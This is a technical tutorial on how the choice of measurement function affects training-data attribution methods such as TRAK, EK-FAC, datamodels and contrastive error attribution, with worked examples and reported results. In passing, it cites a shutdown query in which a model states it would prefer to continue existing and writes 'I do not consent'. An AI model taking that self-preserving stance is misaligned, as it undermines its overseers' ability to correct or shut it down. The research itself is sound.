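*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) considers four choices of φ for image classifiers: correctness, the probability of the correct class, the loss, and the margin of the correct class over the runner-up. The linear regression it uses will not fit all four equally well.

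Correctness, meaning whether the model's answer was right, is the most natural measurement function but the least suitable. It discards the model's confidence, and least-squares regression isn't designed for outcomes that are only 0 or 1. Correctness also often doesn't vary between models. The models that Ilyas and colleagues trained were either all right or all wrong on over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a regression has no variation to explain for those images.

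To choose among the rest, they tested how φ varies by chance. Ordinary least squares ideally assumes that outcomes are normally distributed around the predicted value. They trained 200 models on one random subset of the training images and measured each φ on every test image. Since the data was the same, the scatter over these models came only from the randomness of training. They then tested each image's 200 values for normality. For correctness, probability and loss, the test rejected normality for almost every image. For the runner-up margin, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be for normal data.

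This is indirect evidence for the margin, because it concerns the noise between runs on one fixed subset, whereas linearity concerns how the average of φ changes from one subset to another. A quantity can have normally distributed noise and still depend nonlinearly on the data. Ilyas and colleagues say that their heuristic is neither sufficient nor necessary for the regression to work.

The regression gives better evidence that margins are nearly linear. Its predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins on new random subsets. This shows that the margin works, but not how much worse the loss would have done.

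Ilyas and colleagues also used the sign of the margin to estimate how many training images support a given prediction. They removed the images with the highest datamodel weights, in groups of increasing size, retrained 20 models for each group, and estimated how many removals it took for the average margin to fall below zero. When they tested these estimates by removing that many images and retraining, only 67% of the test images were misclassified. Removing 20% more images raised this to 92%. With that allowance, for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the model misclassify the image.

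### Why TRAK uses the log-odds margin

The logistic regression formula that TRAK relies on is for two classes. A classifier with c classes would normally split into about c² two-class problems, which is too many for ImageNet's thousand classes. Park and colleagues avoid this by using the log-odds of the right class, f. The loss can be written in terms of f alone:

−log p = log(1 + e^(−f))

This is the loss of a binary logistic regression that separates the correct class from all the others. TRAK linearises only f and leaves the nonlinear function on the right unchanged.

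Park and colleagues present the choice of f as a question of how much to linearise. If nothing is linearised, a single correction step has to handle the non-linearity of both the network and the loss, which is essentially what ordinary influence functions do. If f is the loss itself, both are linearised, which they say works badly because the loss is highly non-linear in the log-odds. The approximate training problem also generally has no minimum in this case, because it is a sum of linear functions. Using the log-odds as f is an intermediate choice that linearises the network but keeps the loss non-linear.

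They add that if φ isn't close to linear in the training examples, no method that adds up scores can predict it well. They base the claim that the log-odds are close to linear on earlier theory and on the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They treat the runner-up margin in those experiments as an approximation of the log-odds margin, which is more reliable for ten classes than for a thousand.

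The LDS, Park and colleagues' own evaluation metric, can barely distinguish the loss from the log-odds, because it compares only rank orders. With one query and one model per subset, the two rank the subsets the same way apart from the sign, so a set of scores gets the same LDS with either. The rankings can differ only when several models are averaged per subset. Suppose two models trained on one subset give the right answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999, and two models trained on another subset both give it 0.9. The first subset has the higher average log-odds, 3.5 against 2.2, but the lower average log-probability, −0.35 against −0.11. Park and colleagues average five models per subset, so the choice can affect their LDS to some extent.

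### The correction factor and the ablations

The influence formula requires the gradient of the real training loss for each training example, because that gradient is what the example contributed during training. TRAK starts from the gradient of the example's log-odds, so it multiplies the example's score by 1−p, where p is now the probability of that example's label. By the derivation above, this recovers the gradient of the loss, so training examples that the model already predicts with near certainty get scores close to zero.

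Park and colleagues removed or added parts of the formula one at a time and measured the LDS on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10.

| Version of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.499 |
| Without the factor 1−p | 0.391 |
| Without the matrix that plays the role of H⁻¹ | 0.056 |
| With an extra weighting by p(1−p) inside that matrix | 0.403 |

The factor clearly helps, but the matrix matters far more. In the last row, Park and colleagues included the extra weighting from the logistic regression formula and the scores got worse, which is a reason not to trust the derivation too far. All four versions use the log-odds as φ, so they test the parts of the estimator and not the choice of measurement.

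### Changing the loss on the training side

Yu and colleagues obtained the opposite result with language models. For the query, they always used the log-odds of its one answer token. They computed the training documents' gradients from the negative log-odds, leaving out the factor 1−p. This replaces the training example's real gradient rather than changing φ, so the score no longer estimates the effect of giving that example more weight.

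They tested it on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that traces facts back to encyclopedia abstracts, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest removal, the drop in accuracy on the traced facts rose from 8% with standard TRAK to 40% without the factor. Omitting the factor also helped EK-FAC and a simple gradient dot product at every removal size, and it helped on CATT, their own benchmark of invented facts.

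Two differences could explain why the factor helped Park and colleagues but hurt Yu and colleagues. An image has one label, so 1−p is an exact correction. A document has many tokens, and the TRAK version that Yu and colleagues tested multiplies the whole document by one minus the average probability of its tokens. The checks also differ, since the LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples, while removal depends only on the top of the list.

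Another possible explanation is that the gradient at the end of training is the wrong measure for a document that taught its fact well. Once the model predicts the fact with near certainty, the loss gradient on the tokens that state it is almost zero, even if those tokens caused large parameter changes earlier in training. Leaving out the factor would then compensate for looking only at the final model. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the others.

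### What later work uses

Wang and colleagues use TRAK's measurement function for classification, but absolute error for regression and training loss for GPT-2. They say that the derivation allows any φ but some choices work better in practice, and they don't report a comparison.

In regression, the choice between squared and absolute error parallels the choice between cross-entropy and log-odds. The gradient of the squared error is the gradient of the absolute error multiplied by twice the size of the error, so the two rank the training examples identically for a single query. In a sum over queries, the squared error gives little weight to queries that the model predicts almost exactly, as the cross-entropy does, while the absolute error weights all queries equally.

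The absolute error has a corner at zero, a weakness the log-odds don't share. If a prediction is 0.1 too high and removing some data lowers it by 0.4, the prediction ends up 0.3 too low. The absolute error rises by 0.2, but extrapolating from the initial slope gives a fall of 0.4. Using the prediction itself as φ would avoid the corner, but it would be better suited to explaining why the model predicted that number than why it was wrong.

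For GPT-2, the query is a passage of 512 tokens and φ is its loss, so the factor 1−p applies to each token separately. The tokens to which the model gave low probability largely determine the ranking. Comparing the LDS for GPT-2 with the LDS for the classifiers is risky because φ changes along with the model and the data.

None of these four works isolates the effect of φ. Ilyas and colleagues compared four candidates for φ, but only by the shape of their noise. Park and colleagues changed the estimator but not φ. Yu and colleagues come closest, but they changed only the training side. Changing the query side would have altered few of their rankings, because each query had one answer token.

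To isolate the effect of φ, an experiment would hold the model, the training gradients and the approximation of H⁻¹ fixed, and change only ∇φ. It would need to sum φ over many tokens or queries with a wide range of confidence, because on a single token the loss and the log-odds give the same list of training examples. It would also need to judge every list by the same outcome after retraining, such as accuracy. If each φ were judged by its own value, the log-odds could do better because it finds better training examples, or only because it is easier to predict.

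## The probability of a generated text, token by token

When the question is why a language model wrote a particular text, the usual φ is the log-probability of that text given the prompt. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole completion is a product with one factor per token. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

φ = log p(completion | prompt) = log p(x₁ | prompt) + log p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) + … + log p(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

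The logarithm also keeps the numbers manageable, since a completion of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The tokens of the prompt have no terms of their own and only set the context for the completion.

The shutdown query of Grosse and colleagues has this form, and its completion is a refusal several sentences long. Much other work has traced single-word answers, but Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that attributing whole generated sentences is more realistic and harder.

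This φ depends on one exact string. If the model would refuse with different wording nine times out of ten, those refusals don't count toward φ, so training texts that share the completion's phrasing can rank above texts that share only its meaning.

### One score for each output token

The influence formula is linear in φ, so a training document's score for the whole text is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens. This split adds no approximation beyond those already in the formula.

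Suppose someone asks a model about a painter and it writes "She lived in Ghent." Document P is a catalogue note that places the painter in Ghent. Giving it one more unit of weight raises the log-odds of "Ghent" by 1 and changes nothing else. Document Q is about a different painter who lived in Bruges. Giving it one more unit of weight raises the log-odds of each of the other four tokens by 1. Each entry in the last two columns is the change in the token's log-odds multiplied by 1 − p.

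| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.10 |
| lived | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| in | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Ghent | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.96 | 0 |
| . | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Whole text | | −4.08 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

One surprising token, "Ghent", accounts for most of the log-probability. Because of it, P outranks Q, even though P pushes on one token and Q on four. A document that pushed all five tokens equally would score 1.62, with 0.96 coming from "Ghent". If φ were the sum of the log-odds instead, Q would outscore P by 4 to 1, and biographies with the same sentence pattern would fill the top of the list.

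Each token's score is conditional on the earlier tokens. If the model mentions Ghent again two sentences later, it will probably predict the word with near certainty, so the repeat will add almost nothing to the total score. The same effect can hide the part of a text that the user cares about. In the shutdown dialogue, the model writes that it would prefer to continue existing before it writes "I do not consent". By then the refusal may be easy to predict, so the tokens that state it may get small scores. The user can see this by looking at the scores token by token, and can then limit φ to the tokens in question or measure the refusal without the sentences that lead up to it.

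### Long texts and short texts

Many implementations divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Berdoz and colleagues define their loss this way. For a single generated text, this divides every training document's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

When φ covers several texts, the choice between adding up total log-probabilities and adding up per-token means can change which document ranks higher. Suppose one completion has 5 tokens and another has 200. Document X raises the log-probability of each token in the short text by 0.2, or 1 in total. Document Y raises that of each token in the long text by 0.02, or 4 in total. Y leads by 4 to 1 if φ adds up the totals, but X leads by 0.2 to 0.02 if φ adds up the means. Totals suit the question of why the model wrote the whole collection, because their sum is the collection's log-probability. Means are better for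 a user who wants every answer to count equally, whatever its length.

Length also affects checks that use the probability itself. Berdoz and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, one on Wikipedia text and one on books, and had them generate sentences from short prompts. For each sentence, they trained one copy of the model for ten steps to make the sentence more likely and another copy for ten steps to make it less likely. They then ranked the training passages by how much their loss differed between the two copies. To check a ranking, they took one training step on its top passages and measured the relative change in the probability of the generated text, ignoring direction. For the Wikipedia model, training on the top 20 passages changed the probability by 77% on average, compared with 68% for passages ranked by BM25 and 9% for random passages. For the book model, the average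 change was 471%, compared with 104% for BM25.

These percentages are hard to interpret. If a step raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the probability of a 10-token text rises by 65%, but that of a 30-token text rises by 348%. A fall can never exceed 100%, so an average of 471% must come mostly from large increases. Averaging the change in log-probability per token would avoid both problems. The ranking also ignores the direction of the change, so a passage that made the sentence less likely can top the list. That is a more serious drawback for someone who asks why the model wrote the sentence.

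Berdoz and colleagues also ran a direct retraining test, though only on four texts generated by the book model. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and trained again. The loss on the generated text was higher than when they removed passages chosen by BM25 or either of two other methods.

### Splitting the training document

A training document is also a sequence of tokens, so its side of the influence formula can also be split by token. Grosse and colleagues use such a split to colour the tokens in each influential training text, which shows whether the influence comes from the whole passage or from one phrase. The split could also help someone remove the tokens that teach an unwanted trait and keep the rest of the document.

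Yu and colleagues describe how this works in a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The layer processes every position of the document with the same weights. At position s it receives an input vector a, and b is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. The contribution of position s to the gradient of the weights is the outer product b aᵀ, which multiplies every entry of b by every entry of a. Adding up these products over the positions gives the document's gradient for that layer. If the curvature matrix H treats the layers separately, as EK-FAC does, the score splits in the same way:

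scoreₛ = −Σ_ℓ ∇φ_ℓᵀ H_ℓ⁻¹ g_{ℓ,s}

Here g_{ℓ,s} is the product b aᵀ for layer ℓ and position s, written as one long vector, and the document's score is the sum of scoreₛ over all positions.

For a small case, take a single layer with two weights, for which H⁻¹∇φ is (3, 1). A document has three positions.

| Position | Input a | Output gradient b | Contribution to the gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
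| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | (0, −2) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | −2 |

The document's total score is only 0.3 because position 2 supports the answer strongly and position 3 opposes it just as strongly. Ranking documents by total score would put this one near the middle and hide both effects.

A position's score does not estimate the effect of deleting its token. The input a already carries information from earlier tokens, and deleting a token would change the input at every later position. The output gradient b reflects the loss on all later tokens that depend on this position, so position 2 may score highly because it helps the model predict a word ten tokens later.

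One can also split the document's loss by predicted token and compute a separate gradient for each token's loss. This split is exact too, but unlike the split by position, it measures how much learning to predict each token contributed. With ordinary gradients, it needs a backward pass for every token of every document, while the split by position takes far less computation. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the split by position made the EK-FAC computation take about 45% longer for 2,500 documents.

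### Invented facts with known sources

To test whether token scores help, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. In one task, each fact is about a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. Another language model wrote the training documents as tutorials, test files, cheat sheets and similar texts. The test question has the form "The output of f7(67) is", a phrasing the training documents never use. In another task, the model learns rules that sort objects into two queues by a single property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap.

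Because the facts exist nowhere else, the model could have learned each one only from the documents that state it. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear in the top N of the ranking. With 50 facts, a random ranking has a recall of about 0.02.

On the function task, standard TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50. Part of this drop comes from how heavily TRAK compresses its gradients. When it kept about 127,000 numbers per document instead of 4,000, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25's recall stayed at 1.00 because the function's name appears in both the question and every document about that function.

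Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition, but their experiment can't separate the effect of having more documents from the effect of the model seeing each one less often. Every training run took about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50.

They also added a distractor for each real document. Each distractor copies the form of the test question and ends in the same value but concerns a different function. With distractors in the data, TRAK's recall was close to zero for every number of documents.

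Yu and colleagues then tried two changes to the score of the training document. They switched to log-odds gradients, which drop the factor 1 − p, and they averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. For one model with 50 documents per fact plus distractors, the plain dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both.

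That was one configuration with one random seed. The next table averages over every number of documents per fact and, for the function task, includes the distractors.

| Document's score | Gradient dot product, functions | EK-FAC, functions | Gradient dot product, queues | EK-FAC, queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, mean over tokens | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Loss, sum over tokens | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
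| Loss, top ten tokens | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Log-odds, mean over tokens | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, sum over tokens | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

On the function task, summing the log-odds scores over all tokens works nearly as well as using only the top ten tokens. The mean fails because a distractor has only about 12 tokens and a real document about 250, so dividing by length gives each distractor token about 20 times the weight of a token in a real document. Much of the apparent dilution by irrelevant tokens is therefore an effect of length. In the queue task, where all documents are about equally long, the mean and the sum give the same results.

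For influence functions, the right way to score a document depends on how the training loss weights tokens. Training code commonly averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so every token counts equally, and the right score is then the sum over the document's tokens.

Averaging the top ten tokens also changes what the score means. In the three-position example above, keeping only the best position would give the document a score of 2, although its total effect is 0.3. The averaged score is useful for finding documents that contain evidence for an answer, but it no longer estimates a document's effect on φ and can't identify documents that made the answer less likely.

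Yu and colleagues changed only the training side, so these gains did not come from the choice of φ. For EK-FAC, they also kept the curvature estimate fixed. CATT therefore shows how to treat the training side when the answer is one token long, but not which φ to use for a long completion.

The token scores suggest why the log-odds help. By the end of training, the model had memorised the documents that state the facts, and the average of 1 − p over their tokens was below 0.01, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. The loss gradient therefore favoured the distractors, which the model had learned less well. On the function task without distractors, the token that states the answer appeared among a document's top ten tokens 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance when scored with the log-odds, and at most 1.3 times as often when scored with the loss.

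Recall also assumes that the documents stating a fact are the ones that matter, which does not always hold outside an invented world. On FTRACE-TREX, the encyclopedia benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed all 11,522 training examples annotated as stating one of 50 facts. After retraining, accuracy on those facts fell by 9 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC with the log-odds and the top ten tokens lowered accuracy by 46 points, although that set contained only 28% of the annotated examples.

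Some of the larger drop reflects broader damage to the model, since accuracy on other facts of the same kind, such as other birthplaces, fell by 14 points. The highest-ranked documents seem to include some that teach the model what kind of answer such questions call for. Selecting the top ten tokens instead of using all of them made little difference here, changing the drop by at most 6 points.

### Token influence from random perturbations

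Another approach avoids gradients of φ altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the trained parameters and take many small noisy training steps, with a pull that keeps the model near where it began. At each of many points along the way, they record the loss on every training example and the value of φ. The influence of an example is the negative covariance of the two:

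scoreᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

Suppose the loss on a training token is 2.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0 at four such points, and φ, the loss on a query token, is 1.0, 1.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The losses rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.08, so the score is −0.08. This means that giving the training token more weight should lower the loss on the query token. For well-behaved models, the method agrees to first order with the ordinary influence function.

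A language model computes its loss token by token anyway, so recording each token's loss separately takes almost no extra computation. One run gives the influence of every predicted token in the training texts on every predicted token in the queries. EK-FAC needs a lot of computation up front but then scores many queries efficiently. The covariance method needs no such setup, but it must evaluate all the training and query texts at every sampled point. Kreer and colleagues recommend the covariance method for small numbers of queries and fine-grained questions.

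They applied it to Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and divided each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses to get a correlation. The most strongly correlated pairs included "She" and its French translation "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". These examples are not a test of the method, but they suggest that it picks up more than shared spelling.

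Like datamodels, the covariance method needs only the value of φ, not its gradient, but it avoids training many models from scratch. Kreer and colleagues use it only with losses. Random sampling around a neural network's parameters is also hard to do accurately. The score's definition includes the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, and there is no established way to choose either.

### Token influence changes during training

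The same method works at any checkpoint, including early ones where the model is far from a minimum of the loss. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used it to track token influence as Pythia models trained. They sorted tokens into classes, such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings, and tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text, and averaged the influence between each pair of classes.

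Influence among the pattern-repeating tokens grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research had found that Pythia models develop the internal mechanism for continuing repeated patterns over the same period. Very early in training, learning opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

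A small network that learns facts about animals and plants shows how such a reversal can happen. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, training on dogs improves its predictions for sparrows. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on dogs worsens them. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining without the dog example. They also removed examples for only short stretches of training, and the effect was largest when they did this at the time of peak influence.

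A per-token score from the final model can therefore be close to zero for a token that mattered greatly at step 10,000. Methods that add up scores over checkpoints, such as TracIn, can miss it too, because an early positive influence and a late negative one may cancel. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility of this cancellation but did not test it. In CATT, TracIn with the ordinary loss missed most of the documents that stated the facts, with a mean recall of 0.21 on the function task without distractors, so adding checkpoints was not enough to recover documents that the model had already learned.

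### Why scores average to zero over the model's own samples

A single completion is one random draw from the many texts that the model could have written. Averaging influence scores over a hundred completions does not identify the documents behind the model's general behaviour, because the average tends to zero for every training document.

The proof is one line. Let x range over all the completions the model could write for a prompt, with probabilities p(x). The average gradient of the log-probability is

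Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ p(x) · ∇p(x)/p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The influence score is linear in ∇φ, so each training document's expected score is also zero. The same argument applies to each token separately, given the tokens before it.

The model described earlier gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a training example raises the logit of A by 1, its score is 0.4 when the model answers A and −0.6 when it answers B or C. The average score over the model's sampled answers is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, even though the example makes the model more likely to answer A. The positive scores are smaller but more frequent, so they cancel the negative ones.

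A sample's score is relative to the other texts the model might have written. For a single token, the gradient of its log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. A document that raises the logits of all plausible tokens equally therefore gets no credit, and the score reflects only what is specific to the sampled text.

In the example, the standard deviation of the score is 0.49 for one sample and 0.05 for an average over 100. A program will still sort these near-zero averages into a ranked list, and if it rescales the scores first, readers can't tell from the list that the ranking is mostly sampling noise.

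The cancellation is exact only if the samples come from the model's own distribution, and common generation settings change that distribution. For instance, Berdoz and colleagues let the model choose only among its 50 most likely tokens at each step when they generated sentences about Wikipedia subjects. If the model above can choose only between A and B, it answers A two-thirds of the time, and the example's average score is 0.07. This average is the slope of log(p(A) + p(B)), so it measures how much the example shifts probability toward the allowed answers, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. Scores for texts written by people or by another model do not cancel either, but averaging them is a sensible way to find which data made such texts likely.

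The squares of the scores do not cancel. In the example, the average squared score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Half of this, 0.12, approximates how far the example moves the model's distribution over the three answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. The exact value for the full push is 0.11. A user who wants to know which documents affect the model's answers to a prompt, in any direction, can therefore average the squared scores over samples.

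The average outer product of each of these gradients with itself is the Fisher information matrix, which Grosse and colleagues use as their curvature matrix. They estimate it from outputs sampled from the model, because using the training labels gives a different matrix with less favourable properties.

Finding which documents made a behaviour more common in the model's answers requires weighting each sample's gradient by how strongly the answer shows that behaviour. The positive and negative terms then no longer cancel, and the average becomes the gradient of the behaviour's expected strength.

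## Comparing a preferred answer with a dispreferred one

A contrastive measurement takes two answers to the same prompt and subtracts the log-probability of one from that of the other. With x as the prompt, y⁺ as one answer and y⁻ as the alternative, it is

φ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

φ is zero when the model gives both answers the same probability, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e, about 2.7. Influence scores are linear in φ, so

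score on φ = score on log p(y⁺) − score on log p(y⁻)

One can subtract the two gradients before applying H⁻¹, so a contrast takes little more computation than a single answer. Swapping the answers flips the sign of every influence score. To find the training examples that support an answer, whether it is the model's mistake or the right answer, a user can put that answer first.

### What cancels

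If both answers are single tokens, the contrast is the difference between their logits, because their log-probabilities share a normalizing term that cancels in the subtraction.

In the earlier case, the model answers A, the right answer is B, and four training examples push the logits of A, B and C by (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Measured by log p(A) − log p(B), the examples score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Example 4 now scores 0 because it raises the logits of A and B equally. The exact probabilities match these scores. A starts out twice as likely as B and stays so after the push from example 3 or 4, but becomes about 5.4 times as likely after the push from example 1 or 2. A developer who wants B to overtake A should therefore look at examples 1 and 2.

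In longer answers, the words before the two texts diverge add identical terms to both sums, so they cancel exactly. The model that wrote "She lived in Ghent." about a painter also gives some probability to "She lived in Bruges." Document Q, a biography with the same sentence pattern, scored 0.66 on the first sentence, with 0.61 coming from "She lived in". The contrast removes that part and nearly all of the rest, because a full stop is about equally likely after either town. Q's score may well be negative, since it is about a painter who lived in Bruges. Document P, which places the right painter in Ghent, scores 1.

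The effects of topic, fluency and format cancel in the same way, as long as a document makes both answers more likely by the same amount. This works only if the answers share those features. If one answer is a three-sentence refusal and the other is a one-word "yes", φ still includes differences in length and style as well as meaning.

The gradient of a contrast also doesn't vanish when the model is confident. Suppose the preferred answer has probability 0.99, the dispreferred answer has probability 0.008, and a training example raises the preferred answer's logit by 1. The example scores 0.01 on the preferred answer's log-probability and −0.99 on the dispreferred answer's, so its score on the contrast is 1. Almost all of that score comes from the dispreferred answer, so the choice of that answer matters a great deal.

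### Tracing errors by correcting them

Ladhak and colleagues used the contrast in a method called Contrastive Error Attribution, which finds the training examples that lead a model to write false statements. To create errors with known sources, they extended the swap of "England" for "China" to three more pairs of names, including "London" and "Belfast". The altered summaries for each pair made up between 0.4% and 1.2% of the training data.

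For each pair, they took five faulty summaries from the trained model and put the correct name back. They then trained two copies of the model for three small steps, one towards the corrected summaries and the other towards the faulty ones. A training example's score is its loss in the first copy minus its loss in the second. A training summary that says "China" about an English team scores high because its loss is higher in the first copy. For small steps, this is approximately a contrastive influence score with the curvature left out.

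Finally, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest and used it to rank the whole dataset. They judged each ranking by its average precision, which is 100% if every altered summary ranks above every unaltered one. For a random order, it is about equal to the share of altered summaries in the data. Over the four pairs, the method averaged 93%, BM25 13% and TracIn 3%.

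On the London–Belfast swap, Ladhak and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.4% |
| Without the classifier | 86.5% |
| Without the contrast | 17.7% |
| TracIn | 2.1% |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.8% |

The contrast contributes the most by far. It also seems to work with ordinary gradient products, though the last row adds the classifier at the same time. However, the test suits the contrast unusually well. The researchers planted errors by swapping one name for another, and the correction undoes exactly that swap, so φ contains little else.

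Ladhak and colleagues also tested the method on naturally occurring errors. Of the summaries written by a model trained on New York Times articles, 18.1% named a person who did not appear in the article. The researchers corrected 20 of these summaries by hand, ranked the training data and retrained without the top examples. The rate fell to 11.9% after they removed 20,000 examples and to 5.2% after 50,000. Removing 50,000 examples selected with TracIn left the rate at 17.9%, and removing 50,000 selected with BM25 left it at 14.8%. An automatic filter that removed the 23,000 training summaries with unsupported names brought it to 7.1%. Removing the 50,000 examples ranked highest by their own method also slightly reduced the summaries' overlap with the reference summaries, from 44.5 to 42.5 on a standard scale.

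On restaurant descriptions written from structured data, the method needed only five corrected outputs to lower the rate of factual errors from 6.1% to 2.8%, while TracIn lowered it to 5.1%. These retraining results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the contrast contributed, because TracIn differs from the full method in all three parts.

### Many pairs and the logistic margin loss

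*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses contrasts to find the training sentences from which a language model learns a grammatical rule. Models learn some constructions that are rare or absent in their training text, so other sentences must provide indirect evidence for them. The test material is BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs built from templates. Each pair has two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical.

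The natural measurement for a rule is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. But accuracy has no useful gradient, since it stays constant until a pair flips and then jumps. The researchers therefore start from the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and use the logistic margin loss:

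loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

If these two sentences were the only options, the grammatical one would have probability σ(m), where m is the margin. The gradient of the loss is −σ(−m)∇m, so the total gradient weights each pair's ∇m by σ(−m).

| Margin m | σ(m) | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
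| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |

The weight plays the same role as the factor 1 − p in the ordinary loss, so the choice between the plain margin and the logistic loss matters only when measuring over many pairs. The plain margin counts every pair equally, while the logistic loss gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong, even though a small change in the data won't flip them. Someone who wants to know which sentences would change the accuracy could use σ(m) as φ instead. Its weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which peaks at 0.25 for a margin of zero and is 0.007 for margins of 5 and −5.

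### Removing 60,000 sentences

The researchers trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, using the same data order but different starting parameters. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they computed φ on 307 to 462 pairs and kept the other pairs for testing. They used EK-FAC to rank all the training sentences by influence, and set aside those that contained the construction according to handwritten rules. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model from its original starting parameters.

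For comparison, they removed either 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and similar word frequencies, or the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores. The next table shows accuracy on the held-out pairs for eight of the phenomena, averaged over the five models.

| Grammatical sentence, with the wrong form in brackets | Full data | Random removed | BM25 removed | Influential removed |
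|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress (dresses) crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| There aren't many (all) lights darkening | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Craig explored that grocery store (stores) | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (suffers) | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him (himself) | 77.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
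| No man has revealed more than (at least) 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences hurt accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also specific to the phenomenon, since removing the sentences found for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

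The influential sentences often shared part of the construction's structure. They met the structural conditions in the researchers' rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for pairs in which a reflexive must agree with a subject that contains a relative clause. Shared vocabulary mattered less, which fits the weak effect of removing the sentences BM25 selected.

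Some of the largest drops need careful interpretation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so at 6.3% the retrained models preferred the wrong sentence in about 94% of pairs. A ranking by margin selects the training sentences that push the model towards the right answer and leaves those that push it away, so removing the top-ranked ones can reverse a weak preference. The extra loss was largest where the original models were least accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The researchers caution that for rules the models barely know, removal may only shift preferences tied to BLiMP's templates.

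The experiment gives strong evidence that a contrastive φ finds sentences that matter. It doesn't test whether the contrast was necessary, because the researchers did not rank sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence alone.

### When one answer is enough

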